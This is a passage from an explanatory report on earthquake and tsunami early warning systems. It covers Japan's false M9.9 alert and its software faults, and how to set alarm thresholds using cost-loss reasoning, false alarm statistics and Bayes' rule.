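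According to *2020 年の緊急地震速報発表状況について*, by agency researcher 林元, the software ran several location methods side by side and then checked whether their results belonged to the same earthquake. In July 2020 it wrongly matched a location from an older method with the Hahajima reading from the newer IPF method. The same matching step had caused an excessive warning in January 2018, when earthquakes struck Toyama and the sea off Ibaraki at almost the same time. The agency's annual score for forecast accuracy had been above 80 per cent for several years but fell to 68 per cent in 2020, mainly because of the Torishima warning.

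The distance limit quickly dealt with the symptom, but the matching problem took longer to address. The Japan Meteorological Agency was due to switch to an improved version of IPF as its only location method on 26 September 2023, so that the software would no longer have to reconcile results from different methods. But in 2026 the software again combined parts of two solutions, this time a magnitude from one estimated location and a shaking forecast from another. The agency attributed this to a programming defect.

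The warning would not have gone out if the distance limit had been working. The southern tip of Kamchatka is more than 1,000 kilometres from Hokkaido, and the location the software used for the magnitude was even farther away, so the limit would have excluded every station in Japan. The agency said in its third notice, at 22:40 on the day of the warning, that it had found the limit was not working.

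A month later, on 17 November, the agency announced that human error during a system update had caused the software to include data that it should have excluded because of distance, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. The report does not identify the update, so the distance limit may have been off for days or for years. Besides changing the location method, the agency had added data from new seabed stations in October 2025 and March 2026, but no public information connects the error to any of these changes.

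Even when it works, the rule has a gap because it measures distance from the software's estimated source, which may be far from the real one. In June 2026, the software mistook the Philippine earthquake for one in Miyagi. Stations in northern Japan were well within 700 kilometres of the supposed source, so the limit could not have excluded them.

### Stopped trains and silent phones

Central Japan Railway's earthquake protection system cut power to part of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka. The outage stretched from Shin-Yokohama to Toyohashi and stopped service in both directions until 12:55, Metropolis reports. It lasted about a quarter of an hour, a minor disruption compared with running trains at full speed into a real earthquake, and the railway could end it by switching the power back on.

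A warning to millions of people can overload the services they would use to check it. After this warning, many people went online to find out what was happening. The X timeline stopped loading for a time, and some people could not reach Yahoo's search page, according to 김 (2026), in *"열도 붕괴 수준" 日 '9.9 초대형 강진' 경보에 '혼비백산'…8분만에 취소*.

Customers of NTT Docomo, one of five mobile brands that broadcast the agency's warnings, received nothing. The communications minister, Fujii, said on 20 October that Docomo had reported receiving data whose format had partly changed and that its system could not process. Docomo also told the ministry that it had never before failed to deliver an earthquake warning, as 春夏冬 reports. It finished repairing the system at 19:04 on 17 October, according to ケータイ Watch's *ドコモ、16日地震の「緊急地震速報」不配の原因を解消* (2026). The minister said the ministry would urge the other carriers to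 take any steps needed to avoid the same failure.

Docomo's failure spared its customers a false alarm, but in a real earthquake the same fault would have left them without a warning from their carrier. Their phones would not have shown that they had missed one, because Docomo's service does not store messages for later delivery.

The minister did not say what was different about the data. If the unusual format came with the extreme magnitude or the very wide warning area, Docomo's system could have handled every ordinary warning for years and then failed in the largest earthquake. A perfect delivery record would then offer little assurance, because it would include only the kinds of message the system could already read.

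### Eight minutes to a cancellation

The agency withdrew the warning at about 12:48. Until then it had published no epicentre or magnitude, according to Xinhua's *Japan's weather agency cancels wide-area earthquake warning minutes after issuing it* (2026), so people who received the alarm had little official information to judge it by.

S-waves travel 1,500 kilometres in a little over six minutes. The cancellation came ten minutes after the earthquake, when the strong shaking should already have reached much of the warned area. Many people had already taken cover by then, and learned from the cancellation why nothing had happened.

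It was the first time the agency had withdrawn a public earthquake warning. Its rules provide for cancelling a warning when the software has mistaken something else, such as lightning, for an earthquake, but not when a real earthquake turns out weaker than predicted. The Kamchatka earthquake was real, so the agency seems to have gone beyond its rules. If so, it acted sensibly, because the reported magnitude 9.9 earthquake in the Kuril Islands was as false as one detected from lightning.

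The cancellation went out in the same form as an earthquake warning, and on some phones it set off the same chime. This drew complaints on social media, including a request for silent cancellations. The chime gets people's attention, but people who hear it before reading the message may think a second earthquake is coming.

### What the replay proved

At about 21:30, nearly nine hours after the warning, the agency made an emergency change to restore the distance limit. It then ran the Kamchatka earthquake through the corrected software and confirmed that no warning resulted.

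The replay was a useful test because it used the real recordings and showed that the distance limit was enough to stop this warning. It provided much less evidence about the other fault, the location defect. The agency described the emergency change only as a repair to the distance limit, and did not announce until 17 November that it had corrected the location defect. The software probably passed the replay with that defect still in place, because the distance limit blocked the false magnitude before it reached the shaking forecast.

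During that month, an earthquake closer to Japan might still have exposed the location defect. If enough stations had been within 700 kilometres, the limit would have let their readings through, and the software could have calculated a magnitude using one location and the shaking using another. Two earthquakes at almost the same time, as in January 2018, would be an obvious test. A good set of replays therefore needs events that each test a different safeguard. It also needs real destructive earthquakes for which the software must still issue a warning, because software that never issued warnings would pass the Kamchatka replay too.

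### Testing a rule that rarely matters

The agency tested the distance limit before putting it into operation in 2020. Any tests it ran after the later update either left out the limit or failed to show that it was off. The fault was easy to miss in daily use because the limit affects public warnings only when a distant reading would otherwise have produced a false one.

Suppose that updates or other changes disable such a rule once every five years on average, and that an earthquake that needs the rule comes once every six. If nobody tests it, the rule works for an average of five years and then stays off for another six, until a false warning reveals the problem. It is therefore off 6/11 of the time, and fails in about 55 per cent of the earthquakes that need it. With regular tests and prompt repairs, it is off for roughly *fT*/2 of the time, where *f* is the number of failures per year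 and *T* is the time between tests in years. A yearly test cuts this to about 10 per cent, and a monthly one to less than 1 per cent. A test after every update would have caught this fault before the software went live.

Replaying the 2020 Torishima earthquake after each update might not have been enough to test the distance limit. The false location in 2020 came from the older method, which the agency planned to retire in 2023. Newer software might locate the earthquake correctly and issue no warning, so the replay could succeed even with the limit switched off.

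A better test would isolate the limit. Engineers could give the software a made-up earthquake with one strong reading from 900 kilometres away and check that the reading doesn't affect the magnitude. They could then switch the limit off and confirm that the test fails, which would show that the limit is what excludes the reading.

Routine operation can also help show whether the limit works. Distant stations pick up many moderate earthquakes that do no harm, and a working limit should exclude some of those stations' readings each time. If the software counted these exclusions, a drop to zero after an update would point to a fault long before a false warning did.

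Japan already regularly tests how its warnings reach the public. In a nationwide test of J-Alert in August 2026, equipment started automatically in 1,583 of 1,741 municipalities, 158 did not take part, and in five the message failed to reach residents, according to a headline from 春夏冬's newspaper. A test like this finds broken loudspeakers and disconnected receivers. It would not have exposed Docomo's fault unless the test message had the same unusual format, so carriers also need to test the rarest messages the agency's system can produce, including a warning of a very large earthquake and a cancellation.

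## Choosing the threshold for action

Checks such as a distance limit remove some bad readings, but they rarely make it certain that an event is under way. The system therefore has to act on a probability, and its operators have to decide how high that probability must be before it acts.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have worked with a simple answer since the early twentieth century. Suppose that a protective action costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if the event occurs. Acting costs *C* whether or not the event occurs. Not acting costs *L* with probability *p*, which averages out at *pL*. Acting is therefore cheaper when *C* < *pL*, or

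*p* > *C*/*L*.

Richardson derives this rule in *Predictability and economic value* and lists ratios from studies of real decisions. The ratios are low, at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A council with a ratio of 0.125 should send out its gritters when the chance of ice is above one in eight. On nights when the chance is only just above that, nearly seven trips in eight will be unnecessary, but gritting will still save the council slightly more than it costs.

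Few actions prevent the whole loss. If an action prevents only a fraction *e* of it, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*). For an action that costs a twentieth of the loss, the threshold is 5 per cent if it prevents all of the loss, but 12.5 per cent if it prevents only 40 per cent. For earthquake warnings, *e* depends on the time left. A train with 20 seconds to brake avoids more harm than one with three, so a railway could reasonably require stronger evidence when less time remains.

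The rule also requires a calibrated probability, meaning that events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. Many systems produce a score that only looks like a probability. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) tests machine-learning forecasts at Whakaari, a New Zealand volcano where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019. One analysis assumes that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. The average loss per missed eruption is then $4 million, and the cost-loss ratio is 0.125. Yet the best threshold for the model's output stayed at about 0.85 to 0.9 under a range of cost assumptions. For a second model, also with outputs between 0 and 1, the best threshold was 0.62. An operator who used a threshold of 0.125 with either model would have closed the island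 far too often.

Developers can correct a score by comparing past outputs with what happened, but at Whakaari they had only five eruptions to compare. An AI model's stated confidence needs the same correction before anyone puts it into the formula. Thresholds chosen in hindsight also make a system look more useful than it would be in practice. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) reports the value of its forecasts at the best threshold tried, and states that an operator with a fixed threshold would not have obtained that value. Ardid and colleagues ran one test at 0.6, a more cautious threshold than the best one, and still found a saving of 36 per cent compared with never acting.

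### Two measures of false alarms

Every occasion on which a system could give an alarm ends in one of four ways:

| | Event occurs | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| No alarm | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of real events that set off an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of quiet occasions that set one off:

false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct silences).

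The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are false:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + hits).

The terms "false alarm ratio" and "false alarm rate" are easy to confuse, and specialists use them inconsistently. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) give a "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for American tornado warnings in 2003, but they mean the ratio, since about three in four warnings were false. The strict false alarm rate, which is the share of non-events that drew a warning, must have been tiny, because most places and times had neither a tornado nor a warning. The supplier of a data feed could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 0.001 per cent even if most of the feed's alarms were false.

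The rate also depends on how many quiet occasions someone counts. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, point out that adding ever smaller and more distant earthquakes to a catalogue increases the number of correct silences without limit, while the other three counts stay the same. The rate then falls even though the system has not improved, but the ratio does not change.

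The false alarm ratio and the hit rate both depend on what counts as an event. By MyShake's count, ShakeAlert had sent more than 170 alerts for real earthquakes and one when there was no earthquake, a false alarm ratio below 1 per cent. The Congressional Research Service counted 41 earthquakes for which ShakeAlert sent alerts and 12 that it missed, a hit rate of 77 per cent. But those 41 earthquakes did little damage, so someone who wanted alerts only for damaging shaking would call nearly all of those alerts false.

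Lowering a threshold raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one rate against the other, with a point for each possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, while better sensors or software shift the curve so that the system catches more events with the same number of false alarms.

The cost-loss rule picks out a point on the curve. Let *s* be the base rate, the share of occasions on which the event really occurs, *H* the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. The average cost per occasion is

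*s*[*HC* + (1 − *H*)*L*] + (1 − *s*)*FC*.

A slightly lower threshold pays for itself as long as the extra hits save more than the extra false alarms cost. The best point is where the two balance, and there the slope of the curve is

Δ*H*/Δ*F* = [(1 − *s*)/*s*] × [*C*/(*L* − *C*)].

If the event occurs on one occasion in a thousand and *C*/*L* is 0.1, the slope is 111. Raising the false alarm rate by 0.01 percentage points is then justified only if it raises the hit rate by at least 1.1 percentage points. For rarer events, the required gain is larger.

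### Why alarms for rare events are often false

A person or program that receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(real | alarm) = *sH* / [*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*].

Software that checks a feed once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it is looking for an event that happens once a year, detects it 95 per cent of the time, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm on each check, it will produce an average of 0.95 real alarms and 5.3 false ones a year. Only 15 per cent of its alarms will be real. An alarm is very strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of an event by 95,000, but the odds in any given minute start at about 1 in 525,600.

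The table shows the effect of changing only the false alarm rate. The last column applies the cost-loss rule to an action that would prevent a loss of £10,000.

| Chance of a false alarm per check | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Most it is worth paying to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 53 | 2% | £180 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 | 15% | £1,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | 64% | £6,400 |
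| 1 in 10 million | 0.05 | 95% | £9,500 |

Suppose an AI agent manages deliveries to a depot and receives flood alarms from the feed. Holding the lorries for ten minutes costs £100 and is justified at every level in the table. Sending them by another route costs £1,000 and is justified once 15 per cent of alarms are real. Closing the depot for a day costs £5,000 and needs the false alarm rate in the third row. Moving all the stock to another site costs £9,000 and is justified only at a rate of 1 in 10 million. The same alarm can therefore justify some of the agent's actions but not others.

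The yearly totals agree with the second row. With 6.2 alarms a year, rerouting costs £6,200 and prevents £9,500 in losses. If rerouting cost £2,000 each time, the total would be £12,400, and the business would do better to ignore the feed.

The example keeps the hit rate at 95 per cent throughout, but with real feeds, moving down the table usually means demanding more evidence, so the agent either misses more events or acts later. False alarms also come in runs. A sensor stuck at a high value could trigger an alarm every minute for an hour, and an agent that treated these as 60 separate events would repeat the same mistake 60 times. Counting the whole run as one alarm avoids this.

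The base rate also changes over time. The Japan Meteorological Agency's monthly tally records three public earthquake warnings in 2009 and 97 in 2011, including 45 in March, when the great earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan. Some of those warnings were inaccurate, but aftershocks had made strong shaking far more common. If the event in the example became ten times as frequent, the share of alarms that were real would rise from 15 to 64 per cent with no change to the feed. A fixed evidence threshold is therefore either too strict just after a disaster or too lax in quiet years.

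### Thresholds in California and Japan

Earthquake warning systems usually set their thresholds as magnitudes and intensities, not probabilities. Earthquake Warning California's *Wireless Emergency Alerts* lists a threshold for the government channel that is half a magnitude unit and one intensity level higher than MyShake's. ShakeAlert's *Alert Delivery Thresholds* warns that an earthquake may not activate every channel.

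With a sharp cut-off, a small error can decide who gets an alarm. LAist reports that ShakeAlert first estimated an earthquake near Malibu at magnitude 5.0, the threshold for sending alerts through the government channel, and soon lowered the estimate to 4.7. If the first estimate had been 4.9, phones would not have received an alert through that channel.

An intensity threshold implies a probability of damage, which can be worked out roughly from figures in Minson and colleagues' 2019 study. Intensities IV, V, VI and VII correspond to peak accelerations of about 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent of gravity. Even when seismologists know an earthquake's size and position exactly, the shaking at a given spot typically differs from the forecast by a factor of two. Treating that factor as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale gives the chance of very strong shaking for each forecast:

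| Forecast shaking | Chance of intensity VII or more |
|---|---|
| IV, light | 1 in 2,200 |
| V, moderate | 1 in 44 |
| VI, strong | 1 in 6 |
| VII, very strong | 1 in 2 |

A person at the outer edge of a government alert in California, where the forecast is intensity IV, thus has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of very strong shaking. Errors in the early magnitude estimate would raise that chance, and people nearer the source have a much higher one. Taking cover at such odds makes sense only if it is very little trouble compared with the injury it might prevent, which is roughly true for a healthy adult beside a sturdy table. Stopping production at the same odds would make no sense for a factory that loses a day's output each time.

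Japan sets a much higher threshold for public warnings. They cover only areas with a forecast of 4 or more on the Japanese scale, and Minson and colleagues equate a Japanese 4 with roughly VI to VII on the American one. The table would imply a chance of between 1 in 6 and 1 in 2 of very strong shaking at the edge of a Japanese warning area. In April 2026 the Japan Meteorological Agency issued 91 forecasts to subscribers but only five warnings to the public, and all five earthquakes reached at least lower 5, the trigger level, somewhere. The higher threshold gives Japan fewer needless alarms but leaves more people without a warning before unexpectedly strong shaking.

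A ShakeAlert official told ABC7 News that MyShake's low alert threshold also gives people close to the epicentre more time to react, but extends the alert to places where people may not feel any shaking (*Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*).

Agencies that warn at several levels of severity can also go wrong by treating each level separately. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a rainfall service that issues a yellow warning when the chance of moderate rain reaches 10 per cent. Suppose one forecast gives a 9 per cent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and another gives an 11 per cent chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. If the service treats the three categories separately, only the second forecast produces a warning, although the first implies a 27 per cent chance of rain that is moderate or worse.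 Taggart and Wilke solve this by defining each category as "at least this severe". An agent with separate rules for minor, serious and critical faults could make the same mistake unless each rule also counts the chance of more severe faults.

### The best threshold for each user

Minson and colleagues tested how well an earthquake warning system could perform if it immediately knew the magnitude and location of every earthquake. They simulated ten million earthquakes at random locations across California, drew the actual shaking from its known scatter around the forecast, and counted the outcomes. They got similar proportions when they used realistic earthquake catalogues for San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield.

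When damage was taken to begin at a ground acceleration of 20 per cent of gravity, alerting people only if the forecast shaking reached that level caught just 28 per cent of the damaging earthquakes. The policy missed so many because earthquakes become about ten times as common with each step down in magnitude, so a great many have forecasts just below any chosen level. A small fraction of these shake some places much harder than expected, and they outnumber the earthquakes that were forecast to do damage.

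The remedy is to alert at a lower level. The table shows how different thresholds perform for two users, one whose losses are 100 times the cost of acting and one whose losses are five times the cost. The savings come from the study's formula, which reduces to *H*[1 − *C*/(*RL*)], where *R* is the share of alerts that are real.

| Act when the chance of damage reaches | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Loss avoided, *L* = 100*C* | Loss avoided, *L* = 5*C* |
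|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% |

The first user does best with the lowest threshold, even though four alerts in five are false. The second user could be the study's imaginary printer, who can shut down the presses for $200 to prevent a $1,000 jam. For the printer, a threshold of 5 per cent loses nearly all the benefit. The best threshold lies between the middle two rows, which fits the 20 per cent that the cost-loss rule predicts. Even flawless alerts would save the printer only 80 per cent of the jam losses, because each real earthquake would still cost $200.

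PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* translates the result into about four false warnings for good coverage of the two damaging earthquakes expected in a decade. *C* can be larger. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, for example, costs more than $250 million, and Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning suits such plants. *How low should we alert*, a USGS study of ShakeAlert, reaches the compatible conclusion that public alerts sent only where the system forecasts the target intensity will cover too small an area, even when the magnitude and location are right.

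A feed that sends only a yes or no applies the same threshold to everyone who uses it. Richardson examined one such forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which predicted five days ahead whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40 per cent of the value of a perfect forecast. Those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value. When the centre supplied probabilities instead, and each user acted when the probability exceeded their own ratio, a much wider range of users benefited. A developer who can choose between an alarm and the probability behind it should generally take the probability.

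### What waiting is worth

The choice of threshold also affects timing, because evidence takes time to arrive. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) assumed that a system could process its data instantly, so the only delays came from the earthquake growing and its waves travelling. Under that assumption, users who acted on a forecast of weak shaking got longer and more dependable warnings than those who waited for a forecast of strong shaking. A large earthquake starts small and takes time to grow, so a system that waits for proof that the earthquake will cause damage may get that proof only as the damage begins.

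The false alert at Yibin in August 2026 is the opposite case, in which waiting slightly longer would have been better. The magnitude estimate fell from 7.7 at five seconds to 3.7 at seven, so waiting until the seventh second would have prevented the alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. S-waves travel about 8 kilometres in two seconds, so the wait would have widened the zone without any warning from a radius of about 20 kilometres to 28, roughly doubling its area. People 100 kilometres away would have had 18 seconds of warning instead of 20, before any delay in delivery.

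Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often such a first estimate is right. Suppose that an alarm is real with probability *p*, that waiting settles the matter, and that the delay adds a fraction *d* of the loss if the event is real. Acting at once costs *C*. Waiting costs *p*(*C* + *dL*) on average, because the user pays nothing if the alarm turns out to be false. Waiting is therefore better when

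*d* < [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*C*/*L*).

With a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 and an alarm that is real 15 per cent of the time, waiting is better unless the delay would add more than 57 per cent of the loss. If the alarm is real 95 per cent of the time, waiting is better only if the delay would add less than about half of one per cent. An agent rerouting lorries loses almost nothing by waiting two seconds, or even two minutes, so it should usually wait for the next reading. People near an earthquake's epicentre, however, may lose the whole benefit of a warning if it is delayed by two seconds.

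Waiting did not produce an accurate magnitude at Yibin either. The estimate rose from 3.7 to 4.1 at eight seconds and settled at 3.9, as Global Times reports, while the national network's figure was 4.7. A system that waited for the estimate to settle and used a threshold of magnitude 4.5 would not have issued a warning.

The first magnitude estimate for an earthquake can be far too low, as it was off Japan's Sanriku coast on 20 April 2026. The Japan Meteorological Agency's record puts the magnitude at 4.7 in the first report, 5.3 seconds after detection, and at 6.0 after nine seconds. The public warning went out at 19.8 seconds, when the estimate had reached 7.1. By then the S-waves had travelled about 100 kilometres from the source, roughly the distance to the nearest coast. The estimate later rose to 7.5, and the agency's provisional figure afterwards was 7.7. No rule about waiting two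 seconds would have worked for both Yibin and Sanriku, because the Yibin estimate was falling fast while the Sanriku estimate was still rising.

Within three seconds of the warning, the Sanriku forecast fell back below the warning threshold, and it stayed there for most of the next eleven seconds before rising again. Software that withdrew warnings as soon as the forecast fell below the threshold would have cancelled this correct warning. Engineers can prevent this by requiring stronger or longer evidence to end an alarm than to keep it going. Ardid and colleagues did this for the Whakaari volcano by keeping each alarm active until the model's output had stayed below its threshold for five days. The simulated warning was in force on 118 of 1,645 days, including the period before the fatal eruption.

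### Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Where acting on an alarm does little harm, the arithmetic supports a low threshold, even with many false alarms. But this is true only if people respond to each alarm as they did to the first. At Ontake, a Japanese volcano where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, Ardid and colleagues calculate that forecasts could have cut losses by 90 per cent, with 40 false alarms. Losses would have fallen that much only if hikers still obeyed the closure after so many uneventful ones.

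Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculated the best warning threshold when false alarms make people less likely to respond. In their simplest model, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold *w*, so a service that warns at 20 per cent gets a response from 20 per cent of people. When acting costs very little, the loss prevented is proportional to *w*(1 − *w*²), which is greatest at *w* = 1/√3, or 58 per cent. The ordinary rule would put the threshold near zero. With a milder loss of trust and a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the best threshold was about 30 per cent, and using it instead of the ordinary rule's 1 per cent cut the average cost by more than half. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5 per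 cent.

Roulston and Smith assumed a relationship between false alarms and people's response to warnings that was convenient to work with, and they acknowledge that the real relationship is poorly understood. Studies of tornado warnings in the United States provide the best field evidence, but their findings conflict.

The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false alarm ratio where each one struck. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher. The result held when the ratio was defined over different areas and periods. The study controlled for other influences on casualties, but places with more false alarms may still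 differ in ways its data did not capture, and it is impossible to tell from casualty counts who heard a warning and ignored it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* treats the 2011 season as confirmation, pointing to Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 per cent of warnings were false. But that season was exceptionally violent, and the effect of false alarms cannot be separated from the effect of the storms using that season alone.

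Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, asked residents of the south-eastern United States how they respond to tornado warnings. Neither the false alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether they reported taking protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates were unrelated to the local record. Oddly, people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. These responses are self-reported, and people may overstate how readily they take shelter.

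Part of the disagreement may come from what people count as a false alarm. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, also found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what residents believed it to be, and that definitions of a false alarm varied widely. A forecaster counts a tornado that passes a few miles from a house as a hit, but the household may see it as a false alarm or a narrow escape. These findings do not rule out an effect on behaviour, because people can grow used to sirens without being able to estimate how often the sirens are wrong.

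Laboratory studies control the number of false alarms precisely, and many find that people respond more slowly or less often as false alarms increase. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to workplaces that set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, so that most alarms are false and operators stop trusting them. Results for drivers are less uniform. In the first of two experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, the warning sound missed some hazards. In the second it also gave false alarms, and participants ignored it even when it was mostly reliable. Some of the earlier simulator studies that the paper reviews found that compliance fell as false alarms rose, while others found it about the same at different rates. In one, drivers with an unreliable system coped better when it missed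 a real hazard, because they had not come to depend on it.

The laboratory results are a better guide to control rooms than to public sirens, because participants in an experiment may face dozens of alarms in an hour and risk nothing by ignoring them. A household may hear only a few tornado warnings a year, and ignoring one could be fatal. Ardid and colleagues note that tsunami warning systems have high false alarm ratios and still get people to evacuate. They suggest that trust in the institution, and how it explains uncertainty, may matter more than the number of false alarms.

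Software that follows a fixed rule responds to its hundredth false alarm as it did to its first, so the cost-loss rule needs no allowance for lost trust when the downstream user is automatic. The people who work with that software are more like the operators in the laboratory. An employee who has to approve an agent's response to every alarm, with 53 false alarms for each real event, may start approving or rejecting the responses without looking at them, or switch the feed off.

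## Tsunami warnings that are issued first and revised later

A first tsunami warning is based only on seismometer data. In September 2025 the Japan Meteorological Agency announced that replacement work would interrupt readings at 18 of its tsunami gauges. It said this would not affect first warnings, which it issues without waiting for tsunami readings.

### What the centres can find out, and when

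The Japan Meteorological Agency issues its first tsunami warning about three minutes after an earthquake. It has already simulated tsunamis for earthquakes of many sizes and positions, so its software estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and looks up the closest match. That match gives a wave height for each of 66 coastal regions. The US National Tsunami Warning Center has five minutes to issue its first message. In Owen's *Anatomy of a tsunami warning* (2025), the centre's Dave Snider calls its first messages "largely procedural".

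A tsunami's size depends on how far the seabed rises or falls, which an earthquake's magnitude does not measure. A thrust fault lifts the seabed and the water above it, while the two sides of a strike-slip fault slide past each other horizontally, which usually moves little water. Snider says that it can take up to twenty minutes to learn which kind of fault slipped, and that a great earthquake may still be under way after five minutes.

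Deep-ocean sensors measure the tsunami itself. Each sensor sits on the seabed and records the pressure of the water above it, which changes as a tsunami passes over, and a buoy relays the reading by satellite. NOAA calls its version DART. A sensor can detect a tsunami only once the wave reaches it. In water of depth *h*, a tsunami travels at √(*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 700 kilometres an hour where the ocean is 4 kilometres deep, so the wave takes about 25 minutes to reach a sensor 300 kilometres from the source.

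| Evidence | Time after the earthquake | What it provides | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seismic estimate | 3 to 5 minutes | Location, rough magnitude | Often too low for great earthquakes; fault type unknown |
| Fuller seismic analysis | 15 to 20 minutes | Better magnitude, fault type | Strong shaking can exceed the instruments' range |
| Offshore buoys and deep-ocean sensors | Minutes to over an hour, depending on distance | Wave height at sea | Small waves are hard to tell from noise |
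| Tide gauges | When the wave reaches the coast | Wave height at the shore | Later waves may be larger; a large wave can destroy the gauge |

### Japan, 11 March 2011

The great earthquake off north-eastern Japan began at 14:46, and the agency issued its warning at 14:49. A minute later it published expected wave heights of 6 metres in Miyagi, 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima, and 1 metre on the Pacific coast of Aomori. It had estimated the magnitude at 7.9, but the final figure was 9.0, which means the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as estimated. Several coastal gauges recorded more than 8 metres before they failed, and surveyors later found traces of waves up to 16 metres high around Ofunato, in Iwate. About 20,000 people died or went missing.

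The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) attributes the error to the quick method, which measures seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Above about magnitude 8, these waves hardly grow, because the additional energy goes into much slower ones. The agency also trusted the estimate because it matched the magnitude 7 to 8 earthquake that researchers had expected in that area.

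A slower method should have corrected the magnitude after about 15 minutes, but the shaking exceeded the range of most of the seismometers the method relied on. There was a better estimate from Matsushiro, according to *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*. An official said the agency could not have used that estimate even if it had known about it, because it was not part of the routine. The agency also had no procedure for revising warnings with data from pressure gauges far offshore.

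The agency corrected its forecast after a GPS buoy about 10 kilometres off Kamaishi rose rapidly at around 15:10. At 15:14 it raised the forecast to more than 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima, and at 15:30 it extended the forecast of more than 10 metres along the coast from Iwate to Chiba. According to *First Results of the 2011 Off the Pacific Coast of Tohoku Earthquake*, the GPS buoys rose only 5 to 10 minutes before the large waves reached the coast. Even people who received the first upgrade immediately may have had only a few minutes to act.

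Some residents never received the revised warning, because the earthquake had cut power and communication lines. A disaster official in the city of Iwaki told Fortune (2016) that many residents could not hear any broadcasts, and that many went back after the first wave to look around.

The agency concluded that its low forecasts may have led some people to believe the seawalls would protect them. It had also published the first small readings from the coast, such as 0.2 metres, which may have persuaded people that the tsunami was minor. The agency gave no estimate of how many people either mistake affected.

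### A first message without a number

Since March 2013, the Japan Meteorological Agency has quickly checked whether its first magnitude estimate might be too low, for example from slower waves or the size of the area that shook strongly. One of these methods, applied to recordings of the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, estimated magnitude 8.8 within 140 seconds, though its designers already knew the earthquake's magnitude. If a check raises doubt, the agency bases the warning on the largest earthquake it considers possible in that area. It then describes the expected tsunami as "Huge" or "High" and gives heights in metres only after about 15 minutes. It has also installed three deep-ocean buoys and 80 seismometers that can record a huge earthquake without going off the scale.

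The agency starts with a high estimate because a second message may not arrive. An underestimate is harder to correct than an overestimate, since a great earthquake damages the network that has to carry an upward revision, whereas a downward revision usually follows an event that did very little damage.

The reform also changed how the agency reports observed waves. During a major tsunami warning, it publishes the phrase "Currently Observing" in place of coastal readings of a metre or less. It withholds these accurate readings because people had drawn a dangerous conclusion from such readings in the past. Software that reads the bulletins has to treat the phrase as a missing value, not as zero.

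The Japan Meteorological Agency now forecasts tsunami heights in five classes instead of eight and announces only the top of each class. After the Sanriku earthquake at 16:52 on 20 April 2026, it forecast waves of up to 3 metres, the figure it announces for any estimate between 1 and 3 metres. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20* (2026) reports that the agency warned Iwate and part of Hokkaido at 16:55 and added the Pacific coast of Aomori at 17:08. IntelliNews' *Japan remains vigilant despite easing of tsunami threat* (2026) reports evacuation orders for 182,181 people. The highest wave, about 80 centimetres, reached Kuji at 17:34, according to Dawn's *Japan records 80cm tsunami after powerful 7.4-magnitude quake* (2026). The agency lowered the warning to an advisory at 20:15 and lifted the advisory at 23:45. The error in its estimate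 may have been small, even though the announced height was nearly four times that of the highest wave.

### Hawaii in 1986 and the case for deep-ocean sensors

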